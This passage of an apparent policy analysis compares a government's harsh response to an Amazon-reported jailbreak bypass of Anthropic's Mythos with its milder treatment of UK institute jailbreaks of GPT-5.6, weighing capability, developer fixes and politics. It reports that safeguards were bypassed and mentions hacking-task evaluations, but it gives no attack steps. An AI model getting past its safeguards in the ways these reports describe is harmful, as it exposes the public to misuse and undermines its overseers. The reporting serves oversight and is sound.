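The evidence against GPT-5.6 was stronger, judged by what the jailbreaks could do. Its jailbreaks would probably rank above the Amazon bypass on Anthropic's scale if they gave attackers some capability that other tools did not. Both models later withstood FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, so that test does not explain the difference either.

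The Amazon bypass was more worrying in one respect, because it was simple and worked on a model the public could already use. Anyone who learned of it could have tried it immediately. The institute's experts, by contrast, had privileged access to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had addressed the specific attacks they reported before most people could use the model.

### What might explain the different outcomes?

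Capability may have been the deciding factor. The official quoted by Axios considered Mythos more dangerous than other models, and some evidence supported this. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks and completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in six of ten attempts. But the official spoke in June, before OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6, and how the government compared the two models is not publicly known.

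The developers' responses may also have mattered. OpenAI acted on the institute's findings before release, whereas the government complained that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pause access. This comparison may be unfair to Anthropic. Kahn reports that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how long the company had to investigate before officials demanded the shutdown.

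Politics is another possible explanation. Axios describes a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic over how the government could use its models. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have made tensions worse, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". One unnamed source is weak evidence of a motive, and the calls from Amazon and at least five other companies would have alarmed officials whatever they thought of Anthropic.

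The government may also have changed its approach after June. It had just faced a costly suspension and a public protest from security professionals, and Anthropic had promised closer cooperation. It might have treated GPT-5.6 more calmly for those reasons, even if it considered the two models equally dangerous.

There is too little public information to choose between these explanations. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific reasons, and the accounts of the Amazon report come mainly from Anthropic and Moussouris. The other companies' statements to officials are not public, and it is not known whether government experts reproduced the bypass before the directive went out.

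Outside evidence on Anthropic's models may also become scarcer. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reports that in September the company left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The institute's short test had given the clearest warning before Fable 5's launch that a skilled attacker could make progress against the model's safeguards.
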